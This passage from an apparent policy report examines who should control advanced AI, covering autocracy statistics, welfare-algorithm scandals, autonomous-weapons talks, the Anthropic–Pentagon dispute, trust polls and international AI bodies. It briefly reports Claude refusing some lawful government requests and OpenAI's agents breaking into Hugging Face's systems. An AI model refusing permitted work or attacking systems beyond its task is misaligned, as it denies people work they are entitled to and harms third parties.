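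A growing share of the world's people live under governments that might use AI this way. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) classifies 92 countries as autocracies and 87 as democracies. It estimates that 74% of people, about 6 billion, lived in autocracies at the end of 2025, up from 50% in 2005. Most of them live in countries that hold some kind of multiparty election, but 28% of the world's population live in closed autocracies.

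These totals depend heavily on India. Our World in Data, which uses the same classification, calculates that the number of people living in democracies fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025. India's 1.4 billion people account for most of that fall, so it would be much smaller if India were still counted as a democracy, even a flawed one. The classification is also based on the judgments of thousands of experts. Nord and colleagues do not attribute the decline to AI.

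Their assessment of the United States matters more to the argument about a national AI project. For the first time in over 50 years, they do not count the country as a liberal democracy, because Congress and other institutions restrain the president much less than before. Their measure of legislative constraints fell by a third in 2025 alone. They found American elections largely unaffected so far. Aschenbrenner based his case for a national project on checks and balances that had held for 200 years, and by this assessment those checks are now weaker than when he wrote.

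This part of the record strongly supports the claim by critics of state control that an autocratic government will use AI against unrest. There is moderate evidence that this works. The Chinese study can't show whether a democratic government would do the same, or whether AI could replace enough police and soldiers to make a ruler independent of them.

### How two democracies caught their own abuses

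Supporters of state control expect democracies to find and correct their mistakes. Dutch and Australian officials both used software to recover welfare payments and harmed large numbers of people who had done little or nothing wrong.

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to score applications for childcare benefit. The model was trained on past cases to predict which applications contained errors, and officials checked the ones with the highest scores. One factor in the score was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials applied the law so strictly that a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could cost a family a full year's benefit. Many parents were told to repay tens of thousands of euros. Officials also pursued all the customers of some childminding agencies without using the model, so the software caused only part of the harm.

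Officials initially estimated that about 26,000 parents were affected, and the government later recognised more than 35,000 as victims. Some lost their homes or jobs.

The parents' lawyer, Eva González Pérez, began challenging the tax authority in 2014. The national ombudsman criticised the authority in 2017. That year one of its own lawyers warned in an internal memo that it had acted wrongly, but her superiors did not act on the memo. The highest administrative court accepted the strict reading of the law until October 2019. By then the news outlets *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws were publishing their findings, and two members of parliament kept demanding documents. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020, about seven years after officials started using the model. The cabinet resigned a month later, and Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party won the next election.

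Australia's scheme, known as Robodebt, was even simpler. Australian benefits depend on income in each two-week period, but the tax office usually had only a yearly total. From 2015 the government divided that total evenly across 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman was out of work and on benefits for six months, then earned 26,000 Australian dollars in the other six. The government would treat her as having earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, including the 13 in which she had earned nothing. She would then appear to have hidden income and receive a demand for repayment. She had to disprove the debt herself, sometimes with payslips several years old.

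The government wrongly claimed about 1.76 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people and collected about 751 million of it. In 2014, before the scheme started, its lawyers had doubted that the method was legal. In 2017 a tribunal member ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, and few people heard about the ruling because tribunals did not publish decisions of that kind.

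Victims organised online and told their stories to journalists, and a legal-aid service took a test case to the Federal Court. The government conceded the case in November 2019, more than four years after the scheme began, and agreed to refunds the next year. After an election brought in a new government, a royal commission heard from relatives of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. In 2023 it called the scheme "crude and cruel".

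Both systems were far simpler than today's AI models. Robodebt did a division sum and sent letters automatically, and the Dutch model produced a statistical score. Neither could write, plan or act on its own. Investigators eventually worked out what had gone wrong, which might be much harder with a model whose developers can't fully explain its decisions.

These cases are good evidence for dividing control. No single institution was enough, and some failed. The Dutch court approved the abuse for years, and Australia's ombudsman investigated Robodebt in 2017 without establishing that it was unlawful. Lawyers, journalists and legislators eventually succeeded because each had some power that the government could not take away. Critics can point out that correction took four to seven years, which may be too late if AI systems spread a mistake or an abuse faster than in these cases.

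The cases also weaken the critics' argument that people restrain a government by refusing to carry out its orders. Hundreds of officials ran these schemes, and the lawyers who objected could not stop them. An official who processes one file at a time may not see enough of the damage to refuse.

Both scandals were easier to expose than a secret programme would be, because the victims received letters and knew that something had happened to them. Known scandals also can't show how often democracies fail to catch an abuse, because they include only the abuses that somebody exposed.

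### What governments exempt from their own rules

A government that accepts AI rules for its police and tax office may still exempt its army and intelligence services. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, even if the user is a private contractor. Because the exemption requires exclusive use, the Act does apply if an intelligence service lends its face-recognition system to the police for ordinary investigations.

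This is partly because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. European courts have still limited what governments can do in its name. In 2020 the EU's highest court ruled that governments ordering telecoms companies to keep customers' data could not escape EU privacy law just by citing national security.

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened an AI convention for signature in 2024. Under a similar exemption, governments do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national-security interests, though those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence at all. People still have some protection, because members of the organisation must also obey the European Convention on Human Rights. In 2021 the European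 Court of Human Rights found that Britain's mass interception of communications had violated privacy rights. The case took nearly eight years and arose from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, an American intelligence contractor.

Supporters of these exemptions argue that an intelligence service can't publish how it works or let an ordinary product regulator inspect its tools. The need for secrecy is a good reason to have judges or a parliamentary committee inspect the tools in secret, but not to have no AI rules. European governments have accepted real limits on their police's use of AI, but much weaker ones on the agencies whose abuses would be hardest to discover.

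### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

In November 2026 governments had a chance to limit their own military use of AI. The 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as booby traps and blinding lasers, met in Geneva to review it. According to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating rules for weapons that can choose and attack targets without human control. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted such negotiations to start by the end of 2026.

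UN talks on autonomous weapons ended on November 21. Members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to making it binding. More than 100 countries had supported a new treaty, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). The existing treaty's members decide by consensus, so a few objections were enough to block it. LB.ua, citing The Guardian, reports that Russia dragged out the talks and that the United States also opposed binding rules. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Israel opposed them too.

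Much the same thing happened at the previous review in 2021. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported that Russia did not want to restrict itself in advance. American diplomats preferred a non-binding text, which they thought would clarify what international law already required. That argument has some merit, because the existing laws of war forbid attacks on civilians with any weapon, but they don't settle how much control a person must keep over a machine that selects its own targets.

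The count of more than 100 countries shows that many governments will accept a binding limit, though most of them are unlikely to lead in these weapons and would give up less than their rivals. Ukraine is a partial exception because it is at war and relies heavily on drones, yet LB.ua lists it among the countries that supported a binding protocol or were open to one.

Countries willing to ban autonomous weapons could write their own treaty, as governments did for landmines in the 1990s after campaigners persuaded them. That treaty made landmines less acceptable even though Russia, China and the United States stayed out. Autonomous weapons would be harder to ban this way, because an army can make an existing drone autonomous with a software update, while a landmine is a separate object that inspectors can count.

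In the talks, the states with the most advanced military AI have so far refused binding limits on it, which gives the critics strong support on one point. Their refusal doesn't show that they would abuse AI at home, and American officials can argue that a treaty Russia might secretly break would leave the countries that obeyed it worse off.

### Anthropic against the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department is the clearest test of whether a democratic government will accept limits from outside. It concerns two limits in the company's contract, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted AI contractors to accept "all lawful uses", according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a commentary from a conservative site sympathetic to the department.

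Anthropic argued that current models are not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a person involved, and that large-scale AI surveillance would threaten Americans' privacy. A limit to "lawful" uses is also loose. American intelligence agencies buy commercial data about people, including Americans, that they might otherwise need a warrant to collect, according to a report declassified in 2023. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban such weapons, and the department can rewrite it.

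The department's argument was mainly about reliability. According to PJ Media's account of the court record, Claude had refused some government requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents or intercepted messages describing violence. A disagreement over a sensitive operation abroad added to the concern. Commanders did not want to find out during a mission that a supplier had decided not to perform a lawful task. Supporters of the department can also argue that Anthropic is unelected.

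The department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged both labels in separate courts.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of title 10, which focuses on adversaries who might sabotage military systems | Section 4713 of title 41, which covers "any person" able to deny, disrupt or manipulate a technology |
| Decision | August 2026, against the government | September 25, 2026, for the government, by two votes to one |
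| Main reasoning | Officials wanted to punish Anthropic's criticism and had no good reason to expect sabotage | The company's motives don't matter if it can stop the model from doing what the department needs |

In the California case, Judge Rita Lin found that officials had wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic for its "arrogance". In Washington, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both nominated by Trump, formed the majority. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that they did not doubt the company's "noble intentions". But they rejected its claim that the department had retaliated against its speech, reasoning that Anthropic had lost the work because it refused the contract terms.

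Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, nominated by the first President Bush, dissented. She wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. If stating a limit openly makes a company a security risk, other suppliers that want government work have a reason not to state any limits.

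Both decisions stood after the September ruling, which also let the Pentagon bar contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. The ruling did not bar other federal agencies from using Anthropic's products. Anthropic was considering seeking further review, possibly from the full appeals court or the Supreme Court.

An ordinary buyer may refuse a supplier's terms, and the Pentagon could have ended the contract without calling the company a security risk. According to Lin, the label was a way of punishing the company. Critics of state control can therefore cite the case as moderate evidence that a democratic government will resist outside limits on surveillance and weapons. The case also gives some support to divided control, because a judge ruled against the defence department during a dispute about national security, and the department must comply with that ruling for now.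 But neither court decided whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance, because neither was asked to.

### Whom does the public trust?

The largest comparison comes from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports answers from 28,333 adults in 24 countries and 3,605 in the United States, collected between January and April 2025. Interviewers asked how much people trusted each of four authorities "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively". The table gives the percentage who answered "a lot" or "some".

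| | Own country | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 25 countries | 55 | 53 | 37 | 27 |
| United States | 44 | 43 | 44 | 13 |
| Germany | 70 | 71 | 33 | 23 |
| Netherlands | 68 | 68 | 35 | 25 |
| Greece | 22 | 38 | 37 | 34 |
| Australia | 65 | 59 | 30 | 15 |
| India | 89 | 44 | 64 | 27 |
| Indonesia | 74 | 58 | 54 | 64 |
| Kenya | 54 | 58 | 62 | 61 |
| Nigeria | 46 | 72 | 79 | 79 |
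| Brazil | 36 | 26 | 35 | 32 |

The European Union's large lead in trust over the United States and China doesn't hold everywhere. Nigerians trusted both countries more than they trusted the EU or their own government, and Brazilians had little trust in anyone. Poushter and colleagues did not survey people in China, so the figures can't show what Chinese citizens think of their government's rules.

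The answers probably reflect general feelings about a government more than knowledge of its AI policy. In Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025), 57% of Turks with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view. Among Americans, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted their own country to do so, a few months after a Republican became president. Many respondents also knew little about AI. In Kenya 49% had heard nothing about it, and in India 35% had heard nothing and another 19% didn't answer.

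The Dutch and the Australians trusted their governments more than people in the median country did, despite the benefits scandals. Perhaps the inquiries and repayments restored some confidence, or perhaps most people did not connect old welfare software with AI.

The newer polls cover only Americans and show more scepticism of their government than the 2025 figures, but the questions differ too much to establish a trend. In Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026), a January poll of 1,005 registered voters, 63% lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports a May survey of 2,064 adults, two-thirds of whom thought government policy probably or certainly would not ensure that people use AI appropriately. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing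 too fast*, published by Boston 25 News before the midterms, reports an Associated Press and NORC poll in which 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

Yet Americans still want the government to act. In that last poll, about 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports a May survey of 1,002 registered voters in which 54% said the technology industry should have "a great deal" of responsibility for AI regulation, 51% said the federal government should, and 39% said the states should, so many must have chosen more than one. The same voters split almost evenly on whether the United States should coordinate with other countries (51%) or act alone (49%). In September, after the summer's AI break-ins, most of the 2,051 adults surveyed for CBS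 News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) wanted companies and the government to manage AI together.

That preference mildly supports dividing control, but hardly anyone has asked the public harder questions, such as whether a government should own the world's most powerful model. A person can oppose that and still trust the government to regulate chatbots. Public trust is also a poor guide to whether a government deserves it. Among people in the 25 countries surveyed, Indians were the most confident in their own government, and they were among those who had heard least about AI.

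## The international bodies that now exist

Governments that resist limits at home might still accept them from one another. Since 2024 they have set up several bodies that deal with AI. These bodies collect evidence, host meetings, compare tests and coordinate supply chains. One is supposed to pass on warnings, but none controls a model or a data centre.

### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

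The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance with a single resolution in August 2025. The panel gathers evidence for governments to discuss at the Dialogue.

More than 2,600 people were candidates for the panel's 40 seats, according to IT-Online. The Assembly confirmed the members in February 2026 over the objection of the United States. They serve in a personal capacity under two co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. They review existing research and publish a report each year. Between reports they can issue briefs on urgent topics, which get less scientific scrutiny. They cannot require a company or a government to provide data.

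Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the bargaining over the panel in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and play a bigger role in nominating its experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides wanted to keep the panel independent of big technology companies, yet four of the 40 members work mainly for American ones. The resolution did not specify how the panel would set its own rules. At the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, all member states meet to decide such rules, including how to handle conflicts of interest.

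Governments also approve the IPCC's summaries, and each round of reports takes six or seven years. Approval lets a government object to findings it dislikes, but afterwards it can't easily disown the text. The AI panel's reports don't need government approval. That probably helps explain why its members could publish plain figures on American and Chinese dominance, which governments' joint statements rarely mention. It also means that no government has accepted those figures.

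The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on July 1. Its main warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. The panel also says that governments need evidence to act well, but may be too late if they wait until the evidence is clear. A yearly report is fast by UN standards but slow for this subject. In the three weeks before the first report came out, the Commerce Department imposed and lifted its controls on Mythos.

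The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on July 6 and 7. Every government had an equal seat, which matters to the many countries that Britain did not invite to the Bletchley summit. However, the Dialogue can't make binding rules, so small countries can state their views there but can't use it to constrain large ones.

The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with things such as computing power and skills) first. Most of the other groups, from business, universities, campaign organisations and technical bodies, put safety first. More than 500 submissions asked for the process to continue after July.

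A ranking like this doesn't show how far apart the first and second priorities were. People also chose whether to write in, and those already worried about AI safety were probably more likely to do so. Still, the result fits the African strategies, which emphasise development far more than safety. A minister whose country has few data centres can address that shortage with foreign help, but she can do much less about the safety of models that companies build in California or Hangzhou.

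### Does wider access deepen dependence?

The panel found that the inputs to AI are concentrated in "a handful of firms in a handful of countries". It warned that a country relying on foreign models and cloud services may gain access to AI but lose practical control over its standards and safeguards. Because few states could develop advanced AI alone, the panel thought coalitions would have to pool their money, computing power, energy and talent. It proposed a Global AI Fund, with the UN as facilitator.

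*UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* (McNeil, 2026) argues that this remedy could make the problem worse, because the fund may depend on computing time, models and training contributed by the dominant technology companies. A country could then gain more AI but little more control over it, which is also a common objection to sovereign AI. McNeil thinks the panel treats exclusion from the AI economy as the problem and recommends nothing that would redistribute control. He sees the same pattern in UN policy since 2019, with officials promoting rapid adoption and private investment as a path to development.

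McNeil is a little too harsh on the UN. He writes that the Global Digital Compact largely left out concerns about concentration, but governments did recognise "market power" in it. Under its founding resolution, the panel's reports are also meant to inform policy without prescribing it, which limits how far its members can go in proposing reforms. McNeil accepts that the UN can't redistribute control by binding resolution. He is right that it should at least admit that spreading AI and reducing market concentration are different goals.

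The case for wider access is that countries without AI are badly off too. Doreen Bogdan-Martin, who heads the UN's telecommunications agency, says 2.2 billion people are offline. Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, expects AI to help with health care, farming and preparing for disasters. A clinic that could use a foreign model to read X-rays next year gains nothing by waiting for control of the chip industry to shift. Waiting may even prolong dependence, because a country that doesn't use AI trains few engineers who could run its own systems or inspect someone else's.

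What a country gains from a fund depends on what the fund buys. If it buys credits for an American cloud service, the country can start quickly, but the supplier can cut off access, and the country owns nothing when the credits run out. If it buys chips and pays local engineers to adapt open-weight models, the country starts more slowly but keeps the machines and the skills. McNeil's objection is strong against the first plan and much weaker against the second, although NVIDIA would probably profit from both. A fund that relies on gifts from companies is likely to end up providing cloud credits, because spare cloud capacity costs a company little to give away.

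### The Chinese and American groups

China and the United States have each gathered a group of countries around their own plans for AI. On July 16, 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), it will be an independent intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. It aims to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair".

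Xinhua, China's state news agency, lists Russia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia among the founders of the World AI Cooperation Organization. Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, adds Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, and counts 10 African and 12 Asian members in all. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, which gave the organisation some prestige, though it is not part of the UN.

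WAICO's stated aims include safety, but not inspections, penalties or specific measures against misuse. Its members have a clearer purpose on concentration of power, since Xi Jinping presents the organisation as a way to share AI with countries that have little. That could reduce those countries' dependence on American companies. But the headquarters are in Shanghai and China has far more AI capacity than any other known member, so they may come to depend on Chinese companies instead. How the members vote and who pays for the organisation will matter more than its stated principles. Several founders are autocracies and are unlikely to want rules against using AI to stay in power.

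The State Department launched the American group, Pax Silica, in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to factories and chips. India joined in February 2026 as the tenth signatory, according to News India Times' *United States and India sign Pax Silica Declaration* (2026). The others are the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

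On November 15 the same ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints. They agreed that protecting sensitive technology and critical infrastructure is a "shared endeavor". Sensitive technology covers technology that would give "hostile actors" a military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage, if they got hold of it. It also covers technology whose misuse could threaten the signatories' security. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy systems and communications networks.

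The signatories address misuse mainly by keeping technology away from outsiders. They also want to reduce "excessive dependencies" by using suppliers they trust. An Indian or Emirati official might see relying on American chips as such a dependency, but the declaration doesn't limit what the United States may do to its partners. It also leaves out important parts of the supply chain, because the Netherlands and Taiwan did not sign it. The whole industry relies on the Dutch company ASML and the Taiwanese company TSMC.

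The declaration creates no penalties. The State Department has proposed five working groups on innovation policy, the use of AI in key industries, supply chains, secure supply-chain hubs, and AI security. Officials discussed what the groups could deliver within six months, according to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026).

Real pressure is more likely to come from national law, because the signatories stressed cooperation in enforcing one another's rules on sensitive technology. On the day they signed, the US Commerce Department released a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. The rule matters to countries such as the Emirates, which host large data centres and also trade with China. *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) reports the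 signing and the rule in The Epoch Times, a newspaper hostile to the Chinese government.

Mao Ning, a spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry, responded that countries should not draw ideological lines or form "exclusive groupings". Her description fits Pax Silica reasonably well, but none of the WAICO founders named above belongs to it, so for now each power has its own group of partners.

### Shared tests and a European treaty

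A smaller group of countries cooperates on testing. In Seoul in May 2024, ten governments and the EU signed a statement of intent to work together on the science of AI safety. The network that followed first met in San Francisco that November, as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States; China is not a member.

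In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain and the United States had already dropped "safety" from the names of their own institutes. The new name fits the members' joint work, which is mostly on how to test models reliably. In joint exercises, several institutes have run the same tests on the same models in different languages and compared the results. This is useful because a developer could otherwise point to whichever institute gave its model the best score.

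The network's members test whether models would help with misuse such as fraud and hacking. Like Britain's institute, the network does nothing about concentration of power, which model tests can't detect. The network also can't make a company hand over a model, and most member institutes rely on agreements with developers. The EU is an exception because the AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover. That power comes from EU law, so the Commission can't extend it to other members such as Kenya and Canada.

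The Council of Europe's AI convention is the only treaty among these arrangements that sets general duties on how states govern AI. Countries outside the Council can also join. The United States, Britain, Israel and the EU were among the first to sign when it opened for signature in September 2024, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. The convention takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it, and too few had done so by the end of 2025.

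The convention goes further on political concentration of power than any other text here. Each party has to adopt or keep "measures that seek to ensure" that AI is not used to undermine democratic institutions, including the separation of powers and the independence of judges. A president who used AI to track down opposition judges, for example, would violate the purpose of that article, but its wording is soft, and the exemption for national security gives such a president an obvious excuse. For misuse by companies, each party may apply the treaty's duties to the companies directly or take other suitable measures. Parties report to a joint conference, which can discuss a government's failures but cannot fine it or send inspectors.

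### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, which together have most of the world's counted computing power, are due to hold a separate formal dialogue on AI. The plan dates from Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, after which China confirmed it. Both governments worried about misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026).

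Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first round of US-China talks on AI took place in September, during trade talks in the United States. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng led it, according to United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper. Both are economic officials, which may make the talks easier to keep going but also makes them easier to bargain away in a dispute over tariffs.

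After Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, each government published its own account. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also claimed the two sides had agreed to call the technology super intelligence. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the dialogue and the channel are about artificial intelligence, and the next round is to be held in November.

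The two accounts differ only in the name. The difference could cause trouble if the federal definition of super intelligence that Trump has ordered is narrower than artificial intelligence. An American official might then decide that a break-in by a fairly ordinary AI agent did not require a warning, while a Chinese counterpart expected one.

Neither account defines an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on November 17 that public statements did not reveal who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Specialists who spoke to VOA disagreed about what would trigger one. Paul Triolo thought a likely trigger was an AI agent getting into computers in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such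 as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If OpenAI's agents had attacked a Chinese company in July instead of Hugging Face, Triolo's test would have required a warning, but Chan's might not have, because the damage was small.

Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government has reason to report an accident quickly, so that the other side doesn't mistake it for an attack, but no such reason to report an attack it ordered. The channel is therefore more useful against loss of control and misuse by criminals than against misuse by either state. A warning also reveals something about what a country's models can do, and Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well the two sides protect such information.

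Some commentators have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, but American and Chinese officials have published nothing comparable to the US-Soviet agreements. The 1963 hotline agreement had an annex setting out the cable route and the equipment at each end. A 1971 US-Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents listed the kinds of event that required immediate notice.

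On November 10 Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. According to the Chinese account, they pledged to cooperate more on AI. The American government had not yet published its own account when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared.

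Bessent later told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden had made a narrower promise, that humans would control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put it in writing. An unwritten promise is easier to deny, and "involved" could mean that an officer approves each strike or only that an officer switches the system on.

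It is unclear whether the dialogue's November round took place. The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen, but United Daily News reported that the officials' session was set for November 27. In a November 24 commentary in the Chinese magazine Caixin, Gilad Abiri still treated the session as upcoming. Abiri wanted the two sides to discuss next what developers must do before they release a system. That would be a harder subject than warnings, because requirements would constrain the companies that both governments rely on to stay ahead.

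The dialogue does nothing about the geopolitical concentration of power. If an American AI agent damaged a hospital in Nairobi, the dialogue would give Kenya no right to a warning.

### Who can inspect, sanction or compel

The table covers what each body itself can do. Members may have stronger powers under their own laws, as the Commission does over AI developers. The table omits the Paris Call and the framework proposed in Bridgetown because neither has created a body of this kind.

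| Body | Can it inspect? | Can it sanction? | Can it compel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | No; members review existing research | No | No |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | No | No | No |
| WAICO | No announced power | No announced power | No announced power |
| Network for AI measurement, evaluation and science | No; member institutes test models, mostly with developers' consent | No | No |
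| Council of Europe convention | No; parties report on themselves | No | Only states that ratify it, once it is in force, and mostly through their own laws |
| Pax Silica | No | No; members can use their own export controls | No |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | No | No | No published duty to send a warning |

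## The stronger international bodies that have been proposed

Researchers have designed international bodies that could inspect data centres, punish governments or stop developers. They published many of the designs in 2023, before governments met at Bletchley. Most of the designs would give somebody new power over AI, so the doubts about trusting a national government also apply to these bodies.

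### What an international body could do

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists eight functions that an international body might serve. Four concern the technology: doing safety research, building agreement among experts, developing frontier AI, and widening access to it. The other four concern rules: setting standards, helping countries apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips. The UN's scientific panel now works on building expert agreement, and the network of testing institutes contributes to standards. The United States controls many of the chips, but under its own export law and for its own purposes. Nobody monitors compliance internationally, partly because hardly any binding standards exist.

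*International AI Institutions*, a LawAI review by Maas and Villalobos from the same year, sorts the proposals into seven models: scientific consensus, political norms, policy coordination, enforcement, emergency response, joint research and the distribution of benefits. Ho and colleagues don't list emergency response. It has looked more important since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and no international body had a duty to act.

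Two test cases make the designs easier to compare. In one, a criminal group attacks hospitals with a model that a company built in a non-member state. In the other, the government of a leading member uses AI to keep itself in power by tracking opponents, replacing officials who might refuse orders, and keeping the best models from its critics.

### Inspectors on the nuclear model

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from power stations to bombs. Støre had this agency in mind in September, and OpenAI's leaders had proposed a similar one for AI in 2023. Inspectors would visit large data centres to check that developers were training only the models they had declared. A board of governments oversees the IAEA's inspectors and reserves seats for the ten countries most advanced in atomic technology. The board can refer violations to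 the UN Security Council, which may impose sanctions.

The comparison with nuclear inspections fails on the most important point, which is who would be inspected. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, compulsory inspections apply to countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, and the five recognised nuclear powers are exempt. An AI inspectorate would have to begin with the United States and China, whose position in AI is like that of the exempt nuclear powers. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) add in *International Governance of Civilian AI* that the nuclear powers shared an interest in keeping other countries from joining them. Powerful states have more divergent interests in AI, though they still share a wish to prevent global catastrophes and to keep smaller groups from using AI to threaten them.

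The main objection is that inspections could be used for espionage. Trager and colleagues note that some countries are believed to have used the IAEA to discover technological secrets, and an AI developer's methods may be easier to steal than a centrifuge. Supporters can point to how the IAEA has handled intelligence from governments, which it began to accept after the Gulf War of 1991 exposed hidden nuclear sites in Iraq. The agency showed the material to few staff, punished leaks and let governments brief the director general privately. That record is encouraging, but those governments chose what to share, whereas an AI inspector would need to see things that a developer wanted to hide. Ho and colleagues suggest that automated monitoring might let inspectors examine large training runs without learning the secrets in them.

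An inspectorate would do little about criminals, because it would have no right to enter a non-member state. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three acquired nuclear weapons. An inspectorate would also miss abuses by an entrenched government, because inspectors who check for undeclared training would find nothing wrong with a declared model that the police use to track opposition politicians. Even if the rules forbade that use, the United States or China could veto any Security Council penalty.

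### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues would leave the inspection of companies to national regulators. Their International AI Organization would certify countries, after checking that each had adopted the international standards and could enforce them. The standards might require a country to license three things:

- models trained with more than about 10^24 operations
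- the firms that train them
- data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips

Certified countries would penalize an uncertified country by refusing to import its products made with AI and refusing to sell it chips. They would have to put these restrictions into their own law to keep their certificates. This last rule is clever because each government normally hopes that another will bear the cost of punishing an offender, so nobody does. Under this rule, punishment would happen unless governments agreed to prevent it.

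The design borrows from aviation, shipping and finance. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets safety standards, and countries can bar aircraft from places that do not meet them. The Financial Action Task Force publishes a "grey list" and a "black list" of countries with weak controls on money laundering. Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and South Africa were all on the grey list and got off it by tightening their controls. The United States has never been on it, which suggests that this kind of pressure works best on countries that would lose more from being shut out of a market than the rest of the market would.

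Aviation is a weaker guide because an aircraft has to land somewhere, where officials can turn it away, while a model can cross a border as a download. It is also hard to tell whether a foreign firm used an uncertified model to design a car part. Trager and colleagues accept that export controls would have to change to deal with software.

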